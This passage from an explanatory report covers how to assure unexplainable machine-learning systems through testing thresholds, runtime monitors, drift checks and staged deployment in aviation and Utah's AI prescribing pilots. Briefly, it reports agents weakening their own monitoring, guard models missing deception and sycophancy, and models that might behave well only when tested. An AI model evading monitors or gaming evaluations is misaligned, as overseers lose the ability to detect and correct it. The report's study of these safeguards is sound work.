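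These scores should not go straight into a safety case. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made some model fail, so the set is much harder for models than an ordinary operating profile. The requirement of 16 correct answers is also arbitrary, and it was not applied to people, who got 91% of the original questions right on a single try. A threshold should depend on how many steps a real task has. If an agent must get 20 steps right and its errors are independent, 99% reliability at each step means it completes only 82% of tasks. To complete 99% of tasks, it needs about 99.95% reliability at each step.

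Inconsistent errors are easier to handle than consistent ones because a system can ask the model twice and abstain if the answers differ, a safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to inconsistency and the other half to questions that a model gets wrong on all six tries, where asking again would only produce the same wrong answer. The models also rarely abstain on their own, declining to give a definite answer in only 4% of the responses that the researchers marked as wrong.

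The scoring also penalises some abstentions, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. This lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points on the stricter measure. They argue that a model has no good reason to refuse such simple and harmless questions, and this seems fair here. For a medical system, however, counting refusals as failures would repeat the mistake that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

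Different models often fail on the same question, so a model from another company may not catch the main model's consistent errors. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced only 11. A developer who wants to use another model as the backup would have to measure what share of the main model's errors it catches, rather than assume a figure near 99%.

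## Monitoring the system in operation

Tests and thresholds apply to cases that people collected before release. Once a system is in use, a runtime monitor can check each input and answer as it arrives, and trigger a fallback before a mistake does harm. Slower checks look for a decline in performance across many cases over weeks or years. Neither kind of check requires people to explain the system's decisions, which makes monitoring attractive for interim assurance. However, a monitor has to detect mistakes when nobody knows the correct answers.

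### What a monitor can watch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests several monitors on a small network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The results show clearly how each kind of monitor works, but not the best that monitors can do, because the images were synthetic and the monitors deliberately simple.

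One monitor checked the operating conditions. It took the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejected an image if any value was outside a fixed range, for example if the aircraft was more than three nautical miles out or had rolled more than ten degrees. Engineers can verify rules like these by conventional methods, but the rules cannot catch anything the sensors don't measure. This monitor had no weather data, so it would accept a foggy image if the aircraft's position and attitude were within range.

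To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Dario and colleagues built a monitor that measured each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It raised an alarm if any of these measures was extreme compared with the training images. When the researchers added mild noise to the test images, the monitor caught every error, but it also rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all those the network handled correctly. When they applied a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught fewer than one in six errors. The monitor also does not measure what an image shows, so a motorway of ordinary brightness could pass as a runway.

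They also monitored the network's internal activations. Whenever the network found a runway correctly in a training image, they recorded the numbers in the layer just before the output and sorted these records into groups. The lowest and highest values in each group form a box, and in operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new set of numbers falls outside every box. On ordinary test images, this monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as either of the other monitors. On very noisy images, where the network was wrong 82% of the time, the monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that it checks the activations behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway altogether.

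Some monitors reject an answer when the network's confidence score is too low, as the cut-offs for abstention do. Others run several separately trained networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how to catch the confident mistakes that a cut-off misses by training a second network to predict the first one's failures from past examples. The second network probably catches only failures that resemble those examples. Another approach in the survey uses a robot's earlier visits to a place to estimate how well it will detect pedestrians there, and prevents it from operating autonomously where the estimate is poor.

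Output monitors compare a network's outputs with each other, with readings from other sensors or with physical limits. If the network detects a pedestrian in one video frame, not in the next and again in the one after, the middle output is probably wrong. A car can also compare the distance its cameras report with a laser measurement. These checks don't catch consistent errors, such as missing the same pedestrian in every frame, and a written limit covers only the dangers its author thought of.

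### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can miss some of a network's errors and reject inputs the network would get right. A network may handle its first snowy street correctly but fail on a sunny one like thousands in its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs the network gets wrong, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by the same standard. This standard seems right for safety, but it means that developers who retrain a network also have to retest its monitor, because the retrained network makes different mistakes.

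Even a wrong answer may not be dangerous. The monitor in Lin and Dutta's *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) predicts where a vehicle and the obstacles around it will go, rather than checking whether an input is familiar. It raises an alarm if the predicted paths break a formal safety rule, such as a minimum distance. It uses a version of the conformal methods described earlier that adapts to recent prediction errors, and it continues learning during operation. In tests on model-scale and simulated racing, it caught most violations in good time but also raised some false alarms. The approach works for collisions because a formula can define one, but it offers little for medical scans.

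Developers often monitor language models with a guard model, a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful requests or answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models on kinds of failure outside their training, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found that they generalised poorly. Out-of-distribution detectors, which commonly use the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, caught some of the failures that the guard models missed. Combining the two kinds of monitor worked better than making the guard models larger.

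### When a simple backup takes over

An alarm is only useful if something safe can happen next. ONR describes an architecture, common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, in which a complex component does the work and a simpler one protects against its mistakes. It has these parts:

1. The deep network, or a controller that depends on it, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks the state of the vehicle or plant and its surroundings against limits.
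3. If the system gets close to a limit, a switch hands control to a backup.
4. The backup brings the system to a state of minimum risk, or keeps it running at reduced performance on other sensors.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup system can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 10, so the monitor has to hand over control while the nearest obstacle is at least 50 metres away. This works even if nobody knows why the network failed to brake. Engineers can verify the formula and the switch by conventional methods, so the safety case depends much less on the network.

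The backup depends on the sensor that measures the 50 metres. If the laser can't detect a dark, wet tyre on the road, the backup won't brake for it. A monitor that has to recognise a pedestrian probably needs a deep network of its own, which raises the original assurance problem again. ONR observes that runtime monitoring moves part of that problem from design to operation. It also mentions the reverse arrangement, in which a learned component takes over from conventional control for manoeuvres too difficult to program. This loses the main advantage of the design, because the simple component can no longer override the learned one.

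A backup also needs time to act. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guidance for developers, warns that the company's monitoring runs separately from the software agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo it. A late alarm may be acceptable for a draft document, but a payment or a database deletion has to be checked before it happens. The system must also be unable to interfere with its monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

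### How to score a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. When each answer is simply right or wrong, they are shares of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer.
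- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer.

Dario and colleagues used these measures on 2,212 ordinary test images. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard of accuracy. The last column below follows from the others:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images with an error |
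|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on almost 18% of the images that the monitors accepted. Only the activation monitor did clearly better than chance. The figures slightly understate the value of the operating-conditions monitor, since the aircraft isn't supposed to use the system outside those conditions anyway, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

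A monitor's scores also depend on what counts as harm. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. Measured frame by frame, it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by 6.5%. Over whole simulations, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Each simulation ended when the car braked, so a single false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time. A real car could set off again, so the 80% figure is too pessimistic, but repeated emergency stops would still be intolerable and might cause accidents.

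The right response to an alarm depends on the situation. A monitor may flag a real pedestrian who steps out suddenly as an implausible detection. This error does no harm if the vehicle brakes in response, but it could be fatal if the vehicle ignores the detection.

One study's drone example shows that a false alarm from a safety monitor can be dangerous. The drone has lost its position and must choose somewhere to land, avoiding roads and buildings. A monitor re-examines each candidate site in more detail, and if none passes, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored it as a detector of unsafe sites, but only about a third when they scored the places where the drone would actually land. The second figure is lower because rejecting a safe site sometimes left only worse ones.

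### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor may raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Imagine a network that receives 100,000 inputs and is wrong on one in 1,000. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct answers:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 1,998 |
| No alarm | 10 | 97,902 |

The monitor misses ten of the 100 errors, so the rate of undetected errors falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The system loses about 2% of its availability, and about 96% of its alarms are false. This trade-off is worthwhile if each alarm only switches a machine to a safe mode for a second. It is less so if a person has to investigate each alarm, because someone who finds a real error behind only one alarm in 23 may stop looking carefully. If staff dismissed half the alarms unread, another 45 errors would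 go undetected.

As the network improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false unless developers adjust the monitor. If the network made one error in 10,000 decisions, a monitor that caught nine of the ten errors in 100,000 decisions might also raise about 2,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Operators might reasonably conclude that the monitor was broken.

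The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches 90% of the errors this network makes in use. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 errors happen in fog, which also affects the monitor's camera, and that the monitor catches only ten of those but still catches 54 of the other 60. It then misses 36 errors instead of ten, but the number of alarms falls only from 2,088 to 2,062, so an operator who watched only the alarm count would not notice.

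Developers can reduce this overlap by giving the monitor a different sensor or different training data. As with the backup radar, they still have to measure how often the monitor catches the errors the network makes in use.

### Specifying a monitor for a system nobody can explain

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical machine learning, mostly engineers in the car and telecommunications industries. In conventional software, engineers can place a check along the path by which a fault spreads, but four interviewees said they could see only a deep learning model's inputs and outputs. If a car misbehaved, one engineer could not tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan badly.

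Five interviewees had trouble choosing what to measure or where to set the limits. Many monitors use the model's confidence, but the interviewees did not know how confidence related to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager agreed that monitoring was important and then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Others worried about the drawbacks of monitors, since computers in cars have little spare capacity and a second check on every detection discards some correct ones.

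Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the opacity had nothing to do with deep learning. One engineer's model was a black box partly because the supplier refused to reveal its details. Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property, which would help in that case, though engineers with full access still couldn't interpret the network. They also advise companies to establish how confidence relates to measured performance before basing a monitor on confidence, which is good advice because it requires only test results.

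One developer objected to relying on the monitor alone for safety and thought that the model and the monitor should provide it together. The invented example supports this view, because if the network were wrong on one in 100 inputs rather than one in 1,000, the same monitor would let through 100 errors instead of ten.

### Whether monitoring can stand in for explanation

Monitoring can replace explanation when people can recognise the danger independently of the network and have time to respond safely. A car approaching an obstacle meets both conditions. The backup needs to know how far away the obstacle is and how fast the car is approaching it, and an explanation of the network's reasoning would add little at that moment.

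If a perfect monitor flagged every wrong answer to the question "is there a tumour?", and no right ones, a hospital could reverse the flagged answers and have a perfect diagnostic system. For this kind of diagnosis, a very good monitor is therefore about as hard to build as a very good network, unless the monitor has extra information or the hospital can tolerate many false alarms.

The error in the pneumonia networks that learned to treat asthma as protective would have been harder to detect. Patients with asthma were in the training data, so an input monitor would not have flagged them as unusual. A low risk of death is a possible output, and the networks' activations and confidence would presumably have looked normal too. A rule against classifying any asthma patient as low-risk would have caught the error, but only someone who already suspected the problem would have written it. Explanations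 could help by showing people which failures to look for.

Some researchers try to make the monitor itself readable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method for learning fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, about when a car's perception is unreliable. One such rule might be that the detector is unreliable when rain is heavy and the pedestrian is far away. Engineers can check the rule against experience and use it to restrict where the car drives. The rule describes when the network tends to fail, which may be enough for many safety decisions, but it does not explain why the network gave a particular answer.

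### Drift

A system can also get worse without any single answer looking suspicious. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of learned models are too easy to find to assume that any such model is perfect. They recommend analysing recorded operation statistically to estimate, for instance, how likely the system is to run for the next hour without failing. Such an estimate holds only if conditions in that hour resemble those in the recording.

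*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, distinguishes several ways conditions change. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In concept drift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes, as when doctors revise the criteria for a disease. In label drift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a disease becomes more common. The right answers are often unavailable in operation, so operators monitor the system's inputs and outputs instead. This can miss concept drift completely, because the same scans produce the same outputs even though the correct diagnosis has changed.

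Operators usually detect data drift by comparing recent inputs with older ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of patients in the training data were under 50 and 45% of this month's patients are, the gap at age 50 is 15 percentage points. With 10,000 patients in each group, a gap of about two points is statistically significant but may not affect the system's accuracy. A drift alarm therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't show that the system is causing harm.

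*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers first ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

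Recalibrating the threshold can restore the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms only if the system still gives suspicious mammograms higher scores than harmless ones. The case is good evidence that a system can do well in a large test on stored images and still have the wrong threshold for live use. The live phase did not influence treatment, so the problem was found before it could harm patients.

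### Waiting for the right answers

The 39 months of follow-up also show why hospitals can't rely on measured accuracy alone. A shift in the system's scores can show up within weeks, while some missed cancers take years to appear. A clinic that sees few cancers needs even longer to detect a decline in accuracy. Suppose a clinic sees 50 cancers a year and its system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The clinic should expect ten missed cancers a year instead of five. If it investigates whenever it finds ten or more in a year, it will have a false alarm about one year in 40, but it will also overlook the decline about 44% of the time.

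The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has one of the more detailed published monitoring programmes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms developed there for radiology, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software alerts staff every day to technical failures. Each week, the team checks for drift and uses control charts to see whether any algorithm is running more or less often than usual. The team reviews each algorithm once a year and asks its users for feedback.

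The clearest successes of monitoring were rather basic. It showed that two algorithms' weekly run counts had fallen to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres, had stopped receiving images because somebody had changed the description attached to them and the routing software no longer recognised them. The team corrected the routing rules. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images because of a change in the hospital's computer systems. The team retired it because an alternative was available.

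Both algorithms had silently stopped receiving work, though neither had become less accurate. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem because there were no new answers to check. Finding wrong answers still depended mainly on people. Staff can report errors. For three algorithms that outline organs, the hospital also keeps the corrected outlines, which provide the right answers within a short time as a by-product of ordinary work.

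If software cleared chest X-rays alone, hospitals would lose a source of evidence about its safety, because they could no longer audit disagreements between the software and radiologists. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an April 2026 discussion, makes this point and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. By the rule of three, if they re-read 3,000 and found no missed abnormality, the miss rate among X-rays called normal would have an upper bound of about one in 1,000, provided that the radiologists themselves missed nothing. Incident reports are a useful addition to re-reading but a poor substitute for it, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

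Most hospitals seem to do less than the Mayo Clinic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (September 2026) describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, with informal feedback and occasional audits. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (July 2026) warns that many institutions have no sustainable arrangement for monitoring, so a model can stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed. Better methods exist. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, describes proposals to apply the control limits used in manufacturing. It may be harder to find people with the time and responsibility to act on them.

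### When to withdraw a system

Operators should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, because bad results are easy to excuse afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI*, from November 2026, recommends one threshold for a warning, which leads to an investigation, and another for a threat to safety, which leads to temporary suspension. The thresholds cover serious errors and results for each patient group, as well as average performance. The paper also recommends a plan for returning to an earlier version, and new tests when a change to a scanner, a staining method or the model requires them.

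One study found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. This is not an estimate of the share of medical systems that will decline, but it suggests that operators should plan for decline. When an alarm occurs, they should investigate the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model. If a mislabelled scanner setting caused the problem, a model retrained on the affected images might fail once somebody corrected the setting.

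Successful treatment can make a model's predictions look worse, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed, so a stop threshold based on accuracy alone could lead operators to withdraw a system because it was helping. Operators should therefore also monitor patient outcomes.

Withdrawing a system disrupts work, and operators can measure the disruption before they need to withdraw it. When the Mayo Clinic's algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists drew the outlines by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A hospital that knows this figure can work out how many extra staff it would need during a suspension. But a hospital may keep a doubtful system in use if it has let those specialists go and has nobody left to do the work.

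## Restricting use and widening it in stages

Regulators and developers who cannot explain a system's decisions often start by limiting what it may do, and relax the limits as evidence accumulates. They do this because the system's mistakes do less harm if it handles only simple cases, and because a hospital that does not yet depend on the system can suspend it more easily.

### How limits reduce the evidence needed

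A narrow operational design domain means fewer conditions to test. A driverless car that works by day and night, in dry weather, rain and snow, in cities and on motorways, faces twelve combinations of conditions. To bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 in each combination, its developers need 2,995 tests without a failure in each, or almost 36,000 in total. If the car drives only on motorways by day in dry weather, 2,995 are enough, but the developers must also show that something reliably stops it from driving in the other conditions, such as snow.

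Starting with functions whose failure does little harm greatly reduces the testing needed. Under the rules for large aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For a "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, the limit is once in 100,000 hours. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the first limit, but 300,000 hours without a major failure would show that it meets the second, and 100 airliners could fly that many in a year.

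Banning learning after approval keeps earlier evidence valid, because every hour of operation without a failure is then evidence about the same network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will at first approve only learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that European guidance also requires an analysis of which evidence still holds when the computer running the network changes.

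If a person must approve each decision, that person serves as the backup, so the system can be allowed a higher error rate. In a September 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies similar reasoning to software tools. It says a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on the outputs without such checks, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

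### What aviation has allowed so far

Aircraft engineers assign software a design assurance level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic effects and level D covers minor ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C to E, and only if developers train it on labelled examples before release. Developers cannot avoid this limit by describing the network as a small part of a less critical system, because the network must meet the full requirements of its own level.

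The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its best-known case is a function from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network. It chose a level D function, in which the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. They then agreed on how Collins could use this evidence to meet the existing requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". The FAA did not treat the network more leniently for being only one component of the software.

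Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that authorities can certify new machine learning algorithms under existing processes. The case supports a narrower claim, because the FAA approved a method of showing compliance, which is not the same as certifying a finished product. The function is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can presumably run the old algorithm on any input and compare its answer with the network's. Nobody can do that for a pedestrian detector. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker describing the Collins project argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. This approach works well for cruising altitudes but is much harder where nobody can list the right answers.

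Europe has moved more slowly than its regulator expected. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow it in 2025 to certify a system that assists a human operator. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. But *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI rules. A second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, is still to come. EASA's paper from the same month lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no certified product.

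Meanwhile, EASA has expanded its guidance. In 2021 it covered AI that assists people, and in 2024 it added AI that works alongside them. A draft published in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where the human user may not be present. This expansion seems to depend more on research and trial projects than on experience in service.

### Licensing an AI by experience

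EASA has also considered "licensing" an AI by experience, roughly as authorities license pilots. Pilots pass examinations, fly under supervision and gain permission to fly in harder conditions as they accumulate hours, without having to explain how their brains recognise a runway. This approach suits a system whose decisions nobody can explain, because the licence depends on performance.

Hours of experience are better evidence of a person's competence than of a network's, however. An American airline pilot generally needs 1,500 flight hours. By the rule of three, 1,500 hours without a failure would only show that a network fails less than once in 500 hours. Examiners can accept so few hours from a pilot because they know a great deal about how people learn and which mistakes people tend to make, and they have no comparable knowledge of networks. Networks do have the advantage that identical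 copies can pool their hours, so 1,000 aircraft could collect 1,500 hours in an afternoon, but all the copies also share the same faults.

Doctors have made the same comparison. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want AI that prescribes drugs to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who spend years in education, testing and training before they get a licence. These experts don't necessarily oppose such AI.

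### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that resembles a licence granted in stages. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face from five angles, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne. It can then issue a first prescription, usually within 15 minutes of the patient starting. The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's clinicians handle any medicine that is not applied to the skin.

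The company set out the stages in a post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
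3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events. According to KSL, the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, bringing the total to 600.

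The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also sets non-technical limits, running for twelve months and restricting Nolla to the services in its proposal. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause. This gives Nolla a financial reason to care about errors that the reviews miss.

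Utah set stricter targets for another company, Legion, whose AI may only renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives these conditions for it:

| | Nolla | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Agreement required | 95% | Over 98% |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
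| Agreement required | 95% | Over 99% |
| Later checks | 10% sample each month, plus side effects and referrals | Random sample each month |

Legion's targets seem better designed, because the required agreement rises as doctors become less involved in the decision. Nolla's 95% target would allow doctors to disagree with 25 of 500 prescriptions that patients had already received. That may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs.

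### What a clean record would show

If the system makes no errors on the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its error rate, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. These bounds are useful for common mistakes, such as prescribing too strong a cream, but are weak evidence about rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 would suffer a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 would, so the pilot would probably meet its target of no serious adverse events.

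Meeting the target for agreement would also leave a good deal of uncertainty. If doctors disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets the 95% requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. The uncertainty is greater for small groups of patients. If only five of those 100 patients have dark skin and all five prescriptions are correct, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could help a lot if they included enough patients of every skin type and doctors had established the right answer for each case.

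A first stage without adverse events is even weaker evidence about the AI on its own, because two doctors can stop its worst prescriptions. It is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Each stage also needs to be long enough to show whether patients get better. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so four weeks is too short.

In the third stage, errors become harder to find. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. The extra review of side effects should catch some of the errors the sample misses, but not cases where the rash was never acne and the patient simply stops using the cream.

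Utah's first such pilot shows how slowly evidence can accumulate. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot's safeguards, which include review by doctors for the first 250 patients. After about three months, doctors still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. However, outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities that ordinary use would probably not have revealed, however long the first stage lasted.

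In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Office refused. It found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, and supported this partly by pointing to the doctors' oversight. That is a fair defence of the current stage, but it cannot justify moving to one with less oversight.

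### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Human approval protects patients only if the reviewers notice errors. Experiments suggest that people often follow a machine's wrong answer even when they have the skill to correct it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating attributed to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves and made some of them wrong.

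| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists may take less care in an experiment than with real patients.

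In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with AI answers and some without. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Answers from a reasonably good AI, shown without explanations, raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while answers from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. A bad system can therefore leave patients worse off than no system, even when a clinician makes every decision. The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers resist bad answers.

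Over-reliance also inflates the agreement rates that Utah uses to decide when to widen a pilot. The state may therefore let an AI prescribe without doctors sooner if they check its prescriptions less carefully. For example, an AI might prescribe the wrong treatment to 10% of patients, while doctors accept all its correct prescriptions. If the doctors catch 90% of the errors, they agree with the AI 91% of the time, and it misses a 95% target. If they trust it too much and catch only 45%, agreement rises to 95.5% and the AI passes.

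High agreement between an AI and doctors can also hide errors, because doctors can share a mistaken habit that the AI copies. In early data from the Doctronic pilot, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out shared errors.

EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A better design would have doctors write their own prescription for some patients before they see the AI's. The organisers could also insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Both checks take time, but they would show whether reviewers who agree with the AI 95% of the time are checking its prescriptions.

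### Holding back frontier models

Staging is harder for general-purpose language models, because nobody can list the tasks that users will give them. A developer can still limit who uses a new model and for what. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

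Such a wait gives testers time to find fairly common problems before the model can influence its successors. If staff ran 10,000 varied tasks a day for 14 days and found no serious misbehaviour, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 47,000 tasks. Misbehaviour that occurs once in a million tasks would still have an 87% chance of going unseen. The wait would reveal little about a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, or about subtle flaws in research that take months to surface. It also would not show what outsiders might do with the model, because they would not yet have access to it.

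A fixed wait is also a weaker safeguard than a stage with conditions. Nolla must spend at least four weeks in its first stage, but it must also meet its targets and persuade the state. A fourteen-day wait helps only if people look for problems during it and have the authority to extend it. Anthropic set its limits voluntarily and can lift them voluntarily, and competition now gives it strong reasons to do so.

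The pause on release mainly addresses misuse by outsiders. It does not protect against harm from a model that the company itself keeps using, and it leaves the company without evidence from ordinary users. Releasing the model first to a small group of vetted users would provide some of that evidence at lower risk than a full release.

Delays at a single company may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project modelled a different measure from the same announcement, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. It estimated in December 2026 that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate does not count against waiting in order to test a model, but the company would have to use the 14 days well, because the wait is unlikely to give everyone else much more time to prepare.

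## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Testing, thresholds, monitoring and limits on use each deal with part of the risk from a system whose decisions nobody can explain. A safety case has to show that together they deal with enough of it. The team writing it starts from one main claim and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. If an important claim has no evidence, the team has to say so and explain why the system is safe enough without that evidence.

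### An example from a nuclear site

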